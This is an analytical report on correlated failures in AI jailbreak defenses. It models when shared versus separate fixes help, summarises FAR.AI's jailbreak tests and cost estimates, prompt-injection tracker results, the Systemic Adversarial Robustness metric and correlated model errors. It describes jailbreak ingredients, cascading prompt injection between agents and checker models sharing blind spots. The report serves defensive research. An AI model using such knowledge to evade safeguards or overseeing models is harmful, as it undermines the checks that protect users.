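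### Two developers whose fixes sometimes fail

Real fixes don't always work. Suppose each of two developers independently finds a given attack with probability 0.6, and a fix fails with probability 0.1. Without a working fix, the attack succeeds.

In isolation, a developer stops the attack only if it finds the attack and its fix works, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. It therefore fails with probability 0.46, and both developers fail with probability 0.46², or about 0.212.

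If the developers pool their attack reports, they both miss an attack only when neither has found it. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. In the other 84% of cases both know about the attack, and each builds its own fix. Both fixes fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so:

joint failure with separate fixes = 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.01 = 0.168

If they instead install one shared fix, a single failure affects both:

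joint failure with a shared fix = 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.244

| | Each developer's failure rate | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 0.460 | 0.212 |
| Pooled reports, separate fixes | 0.244 | 0.168 |
| Pooled reports, one shared fix | 0.244 | 0.244 |

Each developer gains equally from the two kinds of sharing, and both reduce the chance that an attack succeeds against at least one developer. However, only the shared fix makes the developers more likely to fail together than they would be without sharing.

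A shared fix could make up for this by failing less often. To match separate fixes, it would have to fail at most 1% of the time, because that is how often two separate fixes both fail. To match isolation, it would have to fail at most about 6% of the time. A joint team with the best engineers from both companies might well build better fixes than either company alone, but the tenfold improvement needed to match separate fixes would be hard to achieve.

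A low failure rate would also take a long time to demonstrate. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails on at most one demand in a thousand. By the same reasoning, a supplier of shared fixes would need about 460 successes in a row to show, with the same confidence, a failure rate of at most 1%.

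The shared fix does worse than isolation because it replaces fixes that the developers would have built themselves. Suppose instead that each developer keeps its own fixes and adds any that the other has built. If only one of them found the attack, both rely on its fix. If both found it, both have two fixes, and the attack succeeds only if both fixes fail. Joint failure is then 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.01, or 0.212, the same as in isolation. Each developer's own failure rate also drops to 0.212, lower than in any row of the table. This assumes that the two fixes can run together without interfering with each other, which is easier to arrange for two text classifiers than for two rounds of refusal training.

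The example favors separate fixes by treating their failures as independent, but Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning applies to fixes too. Suppose a tenth of attacks are impossible for anyone to fix and the rest are easy. Each fix still fails 10% of the time, but separate fixes now always fail together, so the probability of joint failure is 0.244 with either kind of fix. The advantage of separate fixes therefore depends on engineers making different mistakes.

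Some attacks are also harder to find than others. If each developer finds half of all attacks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6. Joint failure becomes 0.285 in isolation, 0.258 with separate fixes and 0.325 with a shared fix. The ranking stays the same, but pooling reports reduces joint failure by less than before because the developers tend to miss the same attacks.

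### When sharing reduces the search

If fixes are perfect, both developers fail only when neither finds the attack. The probability that both fail is 0.16 with or without pooling, as long as they search equally hard in both cases.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model of security spending gives a reason to expect firms to search less once they share. Suppose each developer cuts its red team after pooling, and its chance of finding an attack drops from 0.6 to 0.5. The chance that neither finds it rises from 0.16 to 0.25, which makes joint failure more likely. If fixes are perfect, any drop below 0.6 makes joint failure more likely under pooling than in isolation.

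Neither developer would have an obvious reason to object. Each would have failed 40% of the time in isolation and now fails 25% of the time, with a smaller red team. If each developer's chance of finding an attack falls below 0.6 but stays above about 0.37, its own failure rate is still lower than in isolation, but attacks that defeat both developers become more common.

These limits change if fixes can fail. With a 10% failure rate and separately built fixes, pooling lowers joint failure as long as each developer still finds an attack with a probability above about 0.55. With a shared fix, each developer would have to search harder than before, finding an attack with a probability of about 0.65, to match the joint failure rate they had in isolation.

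Developers could also specialize with the same effort. Suppose A finds 90% of disguised requests and 30% of split projects, while B does the reverse. Each still finds 60% of attacks on average, but the chance that neither finds a given attack falls from 0.16 to 0.07. Specializing would be risky for a company working alone, since it would miss most attacks of one kind. Pooling reports makes it safer because each company learns from the other about attacks it missed.

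### Three theorems about keeping teams apart

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the theory to teams that are not isolated. They use "common influence" for any uncertain factor that affects both teams, such as a correction to the requirements, a set of tests or a change of deadline. They proved three theorems about when one way of developing a pair of versions is at least as good as another, judged by expected joint failure.

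One theorem covers teams that follow identical processes under a finite number of common influences that are independent of one another. If each team instead gets its own independent draw of one influence, from the same distribution as before, and nothing else changes, expected joint failure stays the same or falls. Salako and Strigini call this change decoupling, and it works by removing a variance like the one in Popov and Littlewood's formula.

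For example, a clearinghouse that gives two similar developers the same 3,000 training examples could instead give each a different random 3,000 from the same generator. Each classifier would be as good on average as before, and the two would be less likely to fail together. Withholding the examples altogether would not count as decoupling, because both classifiers might get worse.

Another theorem covers decoupling when the teams' processes differ. It requires that the covariance between the influence's effects on the two teams' difficulties is never negative, for any attack and any values of the other influences. A deadline usually meets this condition, since more time should help both teams with every attack. If the covariance is always negative, so that whatever hinders one team helps the other, the teams should keep the common influence.

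The remaining theorem concerns the choice of method. If two developers using method A have the same expected joint failure as two using method B, then one developer using each has an expected joint failure no higher than either pair. Littlewood and Miller proved this for isolated teams, and Salako and Strigini showed that it still holds when the teams share common influences.

For isolated teams, the proof follows from the fact that (θA(x) − θB(x))² can't be negative. This means the average of θA(x) × θB(x) can't exceed the midpoint between the averages of θA(x)² and θB(x)². Those two averages are the joint failure rates of the unmixed pairs, so if they are equal, the mixed pair's joint failure rate can't be higher.

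Methods A and B in the earlier example meet the condition, because the joint failure rate is 0.13 whether two developers both use A or both use B. Method C doesn't, because the rate would be 0.40 if both used C. In practice, developers will rarely know that two methods are equally good. Salako and Strigini argue that if there is no reason to think a pair using one method would do better than a pair using the other, the rational choice is to use one of each. By this reasoning, developers who have exchanged a jailbreak would do well to respond with different kinds of defense.

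None of the theorems shows whether teams should talk to each other at all. Salako and Strigini say this depends on whether the mistakes that communication removes outweigh those it spreads, and that there is no general rule yet. They point out that a common influence such as extra testing can make versions more alike and still reduce joint failure, because each version improves so much. Boeing's preference for open discussion was therefore compatible with the theory, although Salako and Strigini object to treating complete isolation and no diversity as the only options.

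The theorems also give only the direction of an effect. Estimating its size would require knowing how difficult each attack is, which nobody can measure in full. As a coarser substitute, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring how often each intrusion detector misses each type of attack. AI developers could do the same for types such as encoded requests and long conversations. A single average success rate would not show whether two companies have the same weak points.

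### Attackers who adapt, and fixes that open new holes

The basic models assume that attacks arrive in a fixed mix, whatever the defenders do. This assumption fits a reactor's protection software better than an AI model's defenses, because people who use jailbreaks look for faults. Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attacks, and that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. A joint failure rate of 0.168 therefore doesn't describe the risk from someone who has already found an attack that works on both models, since they can use it every time.

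Adaptation by attackers hurts some pairs of defenses more than others. If two developers both use method A, attackers who learn to send only split projects raise joint failure from 0.13 to 0.25. If one uses A and the other B, joint failure is 0.05 for either kind of attack, so attackers gain nothing by changing the mix. To do better, they would have to invent an attack that is hard for both methods.

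*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini) has since modeled the effort an adversary has to make. Measurements can have the same limitation as the basic models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) cautions that figures on how often AI judges miss the same dangerous actions don't apply to attackers who adapt to the judges.

Popov and Littlewood also assume that repairs never introduce new faults. *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (Popov, 2017) relaxed a related assumption by letting a successful attack create failures that the original software didn't have. A bad fix can also create new failures. Littlewood and colleagues warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that the only good evidence against a new fault is a long period of use without a failure.

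The argument that pooling tests can't raise joint failure fails if repairs open new holes, because a repair could then add to the attacks that defeat a developer. Pooling also leads to more repairs, and so more chances to break something. In the two-developer example, each developer builds fixes for 84% of attacks instead of 60%. Suppose a fix opens a new hole 5% of the time. Two separate fixes would both open one only 0.25% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and the holes might well be different. A shared fix would open the same hole in both defenses 5% of the time. Developers can catch some of these holes by rerunning their old tests after every fix, but only those that let in an attack they already know.

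## When correlated defenses do harm, and when they do not

In the two-developer example, separate fixes ranked above a shared one because only attacks that defeat both developers counted. But someone who wants help with a crime and can use either company's model needs only one of them to fail, so a shared fix ranks above separate ones against that attacker.

### An attacker who can use any model

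As before, each developer finds a given attack with probability 0.6, and a fix fails with probability 0.1. The attacker gets nowhere only if both developers stop the attack. In isolation, each stops it with probability 0.54, so:

any-developer failure in isolation = 1 − 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.708

If the developers pool their reports, they know about the attack with probability 0.84. When each builds its own fix, both fixes have to work:

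any-developer failure with separate fixes = 1 − 0.84 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.320

When they install the same fix, only that one has to work:

any-developer failure with a shared fix = 1 − 0.84 × 0.9 = 0.244

The reversal occurs because any-developer failure equals A's failure rate plus B's failure rate minus joint failure. Each developer is as reliable with a shared fix as with a separate one, so the shared fix lowers any-developer failure by the same amount that it raises joint failure (0.076 here).

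The same sums for six developers, the number of members in the Frontier Model Forum, pull the two measures further apart.

| | Any-developer failure, two developers | Joint failure, two developers | Any-developer failure, six developers | Joint failure, six developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 0.708 | 0.212 | 0.975 | 0.009 |
| Pooled reports, separate fixes | 0.320 | 0.168 | 0.471 | 0.004 |
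| Pooled reports, one shared fix | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

With six separate fixes, there is nearly an even chance that at least one developer fails. Two developers can do better still if they pool their reports, each build a fix for every attack they know about, and both run the two fixes together. The chance that at least one developer fails is then 1 − 0.84 × 0.99, or 0.168, because one fix usually catches what the other misses.

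A shared fix helps against this attacker only if every model within reach has it. Suppose a third developer works alone and fails 46% of the time. If its model is as capable as the others, the chance that at least one developer fails can't drop below 46%, however well the other two cooperate.

### How uneven the defenses are

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests show how much an attacker can gain by choosing. According to the technical report behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as personas, encodings and fake records of earlier compliance. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive,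 and cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks against Grok. In cybersecurity alone, finding one cost about $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

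F5 Labs (2026), a security firm's research group, found that leading models were converging in capability but not in security. Average performance ranged only from about 38% to 53%, while security scores ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. An attacker may therefore have little reason to choose a well-defended model for its capability.

xAI, which makes Grok, is outside the Forum. Google belongs to it, and had been able to exchange jailbreaks with Anthropic and OpenAI for 16 months when FAR.AI tested Gemini. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which other developers already run defenses. That suggests Google and xAI lacked working defenses more than they lacked information, so a tested fix might have helped them more than another report.

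FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers. Cisco tested such attacks on 15 models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Attackers who could keep rephrasing over several turns succeeded between about 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate but did relatively badly against single prompts. There may therefore be no model that is weakest against every method, and an attacker can choose the method and the target together.

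The differences remain large among models released since these tests. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported results from the startup Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from NVIDIA 94.3% of the time.

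In prompt injection, unlike ordinary misuse, the attacker often can't choose the model. An attacker targeting a particular company's assistant has to get past whichever model the company uses.

### When two breaches do more than twice the harm of one

How much correlation matters depends on how much harm a second breach adds. Suppose one breach does one unit of harm and two breaches together do h units. Then:

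expected harm = probability that exactly one developer fails + h × joint failure

With separate fixes, this comes to 0.151 + 0.168h. With a shared fix, it comes to 0.244h because the developers always fail together. The two are equal when h is 2.

If h is 1, a second breach adds no harm, as when an attacker needs only one model, and the shared fix is better. If h is 2, the second breach does as much harm as the first, and the choice makes no difference. This may often be true of prompt injection against unrelated customers. Separate fixes are better only when two breaches do more than twice the harm of one.

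Isolation is much harder to justify. In this example, it does less harm than the shared fix only if two breaches are more than 15 times as bad as one.

The best-known argument that harm grows this fast comes from *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on Microsoft Windows by seven security specialists. They called Windows a monoculture because it had about 94% of the American consumer market. They worried most about cascade failure, in which a worm takes over one computer and uses it to attack the next. If nearly all computers have the same flaws, an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. The Slammer worm spread this way in 2003, although a patch for the flaw it used had been available for six months.

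Geer and colleagues also explained that spare computers protect against random faults but not against worms. Two machines rarely break down at the same moment, but a worm that can take over one machine can take over an identical spare. Protection against worms requires different software. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

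Jailbreaks mostly don't cascade, because getting past Claude's safeguards doesn't make Claude attack GPT. AI agents that read one another's messages are closer to Geer's computers, since an agent that obeys hidden instructions might pass them on to the next agent. If agents from different developers shared one filter for hidden instructions, a message that got past the filter once could keep spreading from agent to agent.

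### Replies to the monoculture argument

Critics replied that diversity is expensive. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardize on one type of aircraft because it is cheaper to buy, fly and maintain, rather than buying many types to keep a design defect from grounding the whole fleet.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later had doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier argued that computers running the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Schneier also thought that two systems are little better than one, and that experts could secure one system better than less expert staff could secure two. A network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so adding a different kind of machine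 gives attackers another way in. Geer still thought in 2006 that the risks were the same as before, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*.

Schneier's point about the weakest part is the argument from any-developer failure, and it applies to AI models whenever an attacker can use any of them. The argument about cost is weaker here, because AI developers already have separate models and safety teams, whereas a company that runs two operating systems has to train its staff twice. For AI developers, the main drawback of staying different is duplicated work.

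The US Air Force faced a choice between uniform and varied software when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. It asked for a workshop of experts, whose findings appear in Fred Schneider's report *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). The report separates attacks that exploit bad settings from attacks that exploit flaws in the software itself. Uniform machines are safer against attacks on settings, because experts can work out one good set for all of them, whereas in a varied network some machine is likely to have bad settings. Uniform machines are more exposed to attacks on the software, because they all share the same flaws.

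The experts believed that bad settings were the more common problem, though they had no data to confirm it, and they advised the Air Force to go ahead. They expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the settings were right, so they also recommended software that arranges its memory differently on each machine. An attack written for one machine would then usually just crash another. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, likewise concluded that a monoculture with such automatic variation is a sensible defense.

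AI safeguards may call for a similar order of work. The jailbreaks that FAR.AI found resemble bad settings because other developers already know how to stop them, so sharing the fixes would remove many quickly. Once every developer has dealt with the familiar attacks, more of the remaining risk will come from attacks nobody has seen, which is where identical defenses do the most harm.

### One model checking another

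Joint failure is the right measure when one company's model checks another's work. For example, a bank might have Claude write code and GPT inspect it for security flaws. An attacker who plants instructions that make Claude add a flaw must also get it past GPT. If the two models have the same blind spots, the inspection adds little protection.

FAR.AI's leaderboard depended on a check of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored all the models' answers. People who labeled 600 answers from earlier tests found that the automatic scoring had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks, so the weak models' totals are probably too low. If GPT-5.4-mini overlooks the same kinds of harmful answer as GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, the scoring could also have missed some of Sol's failures.

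The gain from checking can be very large or zero. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. In the second case, nine of the techniques add no protection.

Their comparison of seven techniques suggests that some combinations are far better than others. The three that fit easily into current training share almost all their weak points, but a less familiar pair, AI debate and representation engineering, shares only one. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of internal activity that go with concepts such as honesty, and adjust them. The weak point both techniques share is that a model may apply what it learned in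 alignment training in dangerous ways elsewhere.

They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently to a more reliable one that fails in the usual way. But if the technique is much less reliable, that can cancel out the benefit, as method C showed. It is also unclear whether debate would work in practice, because no leading developer is known to have trained a model with it.

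Experiments on safeguards against misuse are more encouraging, since much of the overlap that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured arose because some requests are generally easier to get answered. In that case a second layer is still worth having, although it will add less protection than it would if the layers failed independently.

### Backups, costs and attacks that nobody notices

Customers' ability to switch providers also depends on the providers not failing together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Users around the world got it back on July 1, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Until then, customers could use other models. If a shared classifier had let the same jailbreak through at every company, the government might have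 restricted several models at once, and switching would have been much harder.

Identical defenses also let an attacker spread the cost of one attack over every target. Suppose it costs $14,000 to find a way past a good defense, and breaking into one company's AI service is worth $5,000 to the attacker. Attacking six companies with different defenses would lose money, but if all six use the same defense, the attacker spends $14,000 once and gains $30,000. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' measure, Systemic Adversarial Robustness, builds on a similar idea by counting how many attacks it takes to defeat a chosen share of models. A shared defense could still be the better choice if the companies combined their budgets and raised the cost of beating it, in this example to more than $30,000.

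Joint failure may matter mainly because sharing depends on somebody noticing the attack. A developer whose safeguards block a new jailbreak can study it and warn the others. If the jailbreak gets past every developer's safeguards, it may go undetected.

Suppose that when one developer stops an attack, it warns the other, which closes the gap within a week. An attack that neither developer stops remains usable for a year. The average attack then works against at least one developer for about 9 weeks with separate fixes (0.151 × 1 + 0.168 × 52) and almost 13 weeks with a shared fix.

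With six developers, the difference is much greater. The average attack stays usable for about five days with separate fixes, compared with more than five weeks with a shared fix. An attack is more likely to succeed somewhere when the fixes are separate, but it nearly always reaches at least one developer who can report it. An attacker who can use any model might therefore do better over time against the shared fix.

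That result generously assumes that the fixes fail independently, that the developer that blocks the attack recognizes it as new, and that every repair works. Developers also learn of attacks from bug bounties and outside researchers, which would shorten the one-year period. But if attacks that defeat everyone last more than twice as long as those that one developer catches, separate fixes do better in the two-developer example, even when all that matters is whether at least one developer fails.

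### Better for each developer and worse for everyone

Developers may settle on a shared fix even where separate ones would be safer overall. If a shared fix fails 8% of the time and developers' own fixes fail 10% of the time, a developer that adopts the shared fix cuts its own failure rate from 24.4% to 22.7%. But if both developers adopt it, the rate at which they fail together rises from 16.8% to 22.7%. Each developer's product becomes safer, while customers who relied on the second developer to catch what the first one missed are worse off.

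Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a more accurate tool can leave its users worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

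If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses later gets the algorithm's second choice, so one bad ranking can spoil both hires. A firm that uses its own staff gets a fresh opinion. The theorem requires two conditions:

- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is better, on average, than the next person on the same list.
- A firm that chooses later does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then tends to leave better people behind.

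The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own staff because they provide a fresh opinion. The algorithm then improves until the other firm does equally well with either. By the condition about rivals, both firms are then worse off using the algorithm than if both used their own staff. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, even though both would be better off without it.

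The result holds only in a limited range of cases. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, both firms gain from using it. In one standard model of how people rank things, firms do as well with a shared ranking as with separate, equally accurate ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

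The losses can also be small. In one of their examples, hiring quality fell by about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg) proves more generally that firms that each choose the best advice for themselves still get at least half the total value they could have had. This assumes that no candidate has negative value and, roughly, that the advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the advice is systematically biased, the guarantee weakens gradually as the bias grows and disappears only if the bias can be arbitrarily large.

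The theorem doesn't apply directly to safeguards, because two developers can both stop the same attack, while two firms can't hire the same person. But the incentive is similar, because neither developer has a reason to consider the value of making its defense different from the other's.

Kleinberg and Raghavan mention another harm that carries over more easily. If all employers use one algorithm, an applicant it rejects may not find work anywhere. With AI developers, a security researcher whose request one company's classifier blocks by mistake can usually try another company. Suppose each of three companies wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests. If their mistakes are independent, all three block only eight legitimate requests in a million, compared with 20,000 if they use the same classifier. The real number would fall somewhere in between, because some legitimate requests look suspicious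 enough that any classifier would block them.

### Which measure applies

Littlewood and Strigini warned against judging diversity without reference to a specific system and the threats it faces. For AI safeguards, the choice between a shared fix and equally reliable separate ones depends on the situation.

| Situation | What to measure | Which kind of fix it favors |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can use any developer's model | Any-developer failure | Shared, if every model within reach has it |
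| Attackers can't choose the model, and the harm simply adds up | Average failure rate | Neither |
| One developer's model or classifier checks another's output | Joint failure | Separate |
| Customers need another provider when one fails | Joint failure | Separate |
| Two breaches do more than twice the harm of one | Expected harm, with extra weight on joint failure | Separate |
| An attacker can use one expensive attack on many targets | Attacker's cost per target | Separate, unless the shared fix is much harder to beat |
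| Legitimate users need somewhere else to go after a false alarm | Requests that every developer wrongly blocks | Separate |
| Developers rely on one another to notice new attacks | How long an attack stays usable | Separate, if attacks that nobody stops last much longer |

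## Measurements of shared weaknesses across AI models

The harm from a shared fix depends on how often one attack defeats several models, and few published tests measure that. Most report an attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that work on a single model. If two models each fail against 20% of attacks, the share that defeats both could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how many of those attacks are the same. FAR.AI's totals for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, don't show how many attacks worked on both.

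A transfer rate comes closer to measuring shared weaknesses. Testers collect attacks that work on model A, try them on model B and count how many still work. If A fails against 20% of attacks and 60% of those also work on B, both models fail against 12% of attacks (0.2 × 0.6). If B fails against no other attacks, the transfer rate from B to A is 100%, so testers have to measure both directions.

Transfer rates don't show how many attacks it takes to defeat every model in a group. For example, three attacks might each defeat two of four models. If the first works on A and B and the second on C and D, those two are enough to defeat all four. If all three work on A and each works on a different second model, the attacker needs all three.

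### Counting the attacks that defeat a whole pool

In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues introduced Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) to measure this. For a pool of M models:

SAR = k / M

Here k is the smallest number of attacks that together defeat at least a share 1 − δ of the models in the pool, where δ is the share that may survive. If δ is zero, the attacks must defeat every model. A model counts as defeated if any one of the attacks succeeds against it. Testers calculate k for each of many harmful requests and average the results.

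Two pools of four models show what SAR adds to success rates.

| | Attack 1 defeats | Attack 2 defeats | Attack 3 defeats | Attack 4 defeats | Attacks needed for all four models | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared weakness | A, B, C and D | none | none | none | 1 | 0.25 |
| Separate weaknesses | A | B | C | D | 4 | 1 |

Every model in both pools fails against one attack in four, so the attack success rates are identical. But the models in the first pool all fail against the same attack, so an attacker who finds it can defeat the whole pool, whereas defeating every model in the second pool takes four different attacks.

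SAR is also 1 if no set of attacks reaches the target. A high value can therefore mean that every model has its own weakness, or that the testers couldn't break enough of them. Comparisons are safest between pools of the same size, because a single attack that defeats every model gives a SAR of 0.25 for four models and 0.05 for twenty.

This is a set-cover problem. Each attack covers the models it defeats, and the goal is to cover the whole pool with as few attacks as possible. With eight models and a complete list of attacks, a computer could try every combination. Nobody has the complete list, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search in steps. They look for an attack that defeats as many models as possible, then look for another that works on the rest.

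If every step of the search finds the best attack available, the final count of attacks is provably at most 1 + ln(n) times the true minimum, where n is the number of models to defeat. For eight models, that is about three times the minimum. A search can also miss attacks altogether, and nobody can put a general limit on that error. Both errors usually make a pool of models look more varied than it is.

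### Pools of models before and after a shared teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried SAR on three pools of 20 small classifiers that recognize handwritten digits. The classifiers in the least varied pool had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Those in the middle pool also differed in their data samples and training settings, and the most varied pool added several network designs. An attack here is a slight change to an image that makes a classifier change its answer.

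The most varied pool had a clearly higher SAR than the other two, even when the researchers allowed larger changes to the images. Its classifiers were also a little more accurate (99.2% on average, against 98.0% and 98.3%), so part of the difference may come from their accuracy rather than their variety.

The researchers then trained the 20 most varied classifiers further, on 240,000 images that a single teacher model had labeled. Of the work's experiments, this one is closest to a clearinghouse that sends every developer the same labeled file. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially. A developer testing only its own classifier would not have noticed the change, because attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before.

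For language models, the teachers were DeepSeek's R1 and Claude Opus. The researchers trained pools of open models on text from R1, then on text attributed to Opus. They tested each pool at every stage with 100 harmful requests and used an automatic classifier to identify harmful answers.

| Average number of attacks needed to defeat every model | Original models | After R1 | After R1 and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
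| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

The pool of eight lost the most from the first teacher and the pool of six lost the most from the second, so neither teacher was consistently worse. After R1, the number of attacks needed to defeat all the models in the pool of eight fell by 25%, and the number needed to defeat six of them fell by 31%.

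The researchers also followed the change in another pool of ten small models during training on R1's text. SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the percentage of attacks that a model withstands, fell by 5.3%. SAR also fell sooner, dropping markedly after a twentieth of one pass through the training data, while individual robustness took about three times as long.

These results are good evidence that models can become easier to defeat together faster than they become easier to defeat alone. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers compared each pool only with itself before training. To separate the effect of a common teacher from that of any extra training, they would also need a pool in which each model learned from a different teacher.

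Extra training may weaken a model's refusals regardless of the teacher, and SAR falls both when models get weaker and when they get more alike. A model that answers the plain harmful request is treated as defeated without any attack, which lowers the count further. The original models in the pool of six had no safety training, so the row for that pool can't show what happens to working safeguards.

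All the language models were open, and the attacker had full access to them. The tests included nothing like the classifiers and account monitoring that surround Claude or GPT. The main results use one family of attacks, though an appendix reports the same trend with others.

Sharing a teacher also differs from sharing threat reports because a teacher's text affects almost all of a model's answers, while a developer that trains on a competitor's jailbreaks is trying to close particular gaps. If the developer succeeds, some attacks will no longer work on any model in the pool, and SAR could rise.

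### Wrong answers on exams

Companies rarely publish which attacks defeat their models, but public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered the same multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline because most exams include wrong answers that seem plausible to everybody. Even so, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong,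 and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they were from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1% by chance alone, so their results match on 82%. A score of similarity should count only agreement beyond that:

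similarity = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. It would be 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always match. Goel and colleagues' version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability a model gives each answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They did not establish why it happens.

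Models are also worse at judging other models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model correct only 67% of the time.

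Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where a wrongly rejected applicant is like a legitimate user whose request one company blocks by mistake. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Competent recruiters at all 20 firms would presumably have rejected some of those applicants as unsuitable too, so shared mistakes explain only part of the gap.

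These findings don't cover jailbreaks, and the models in both studies are at least 18 months old. Models that make similar mistakes on exams don't necessarily have equally similar safeguards, since companies train and test safeguards separately from general knowledge.

### Separate programs from one specification

Software engineers have measured coincident failures for much longer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, without communicating with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version then ran on a million random inputs.

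*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the program versions were extremely reliable individually, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if they failed independently. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

Supporters of writing several versions of a program objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had done. The number of shared failures does seem to depend on how people work. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which better training and stable specifications greatly reduced it.

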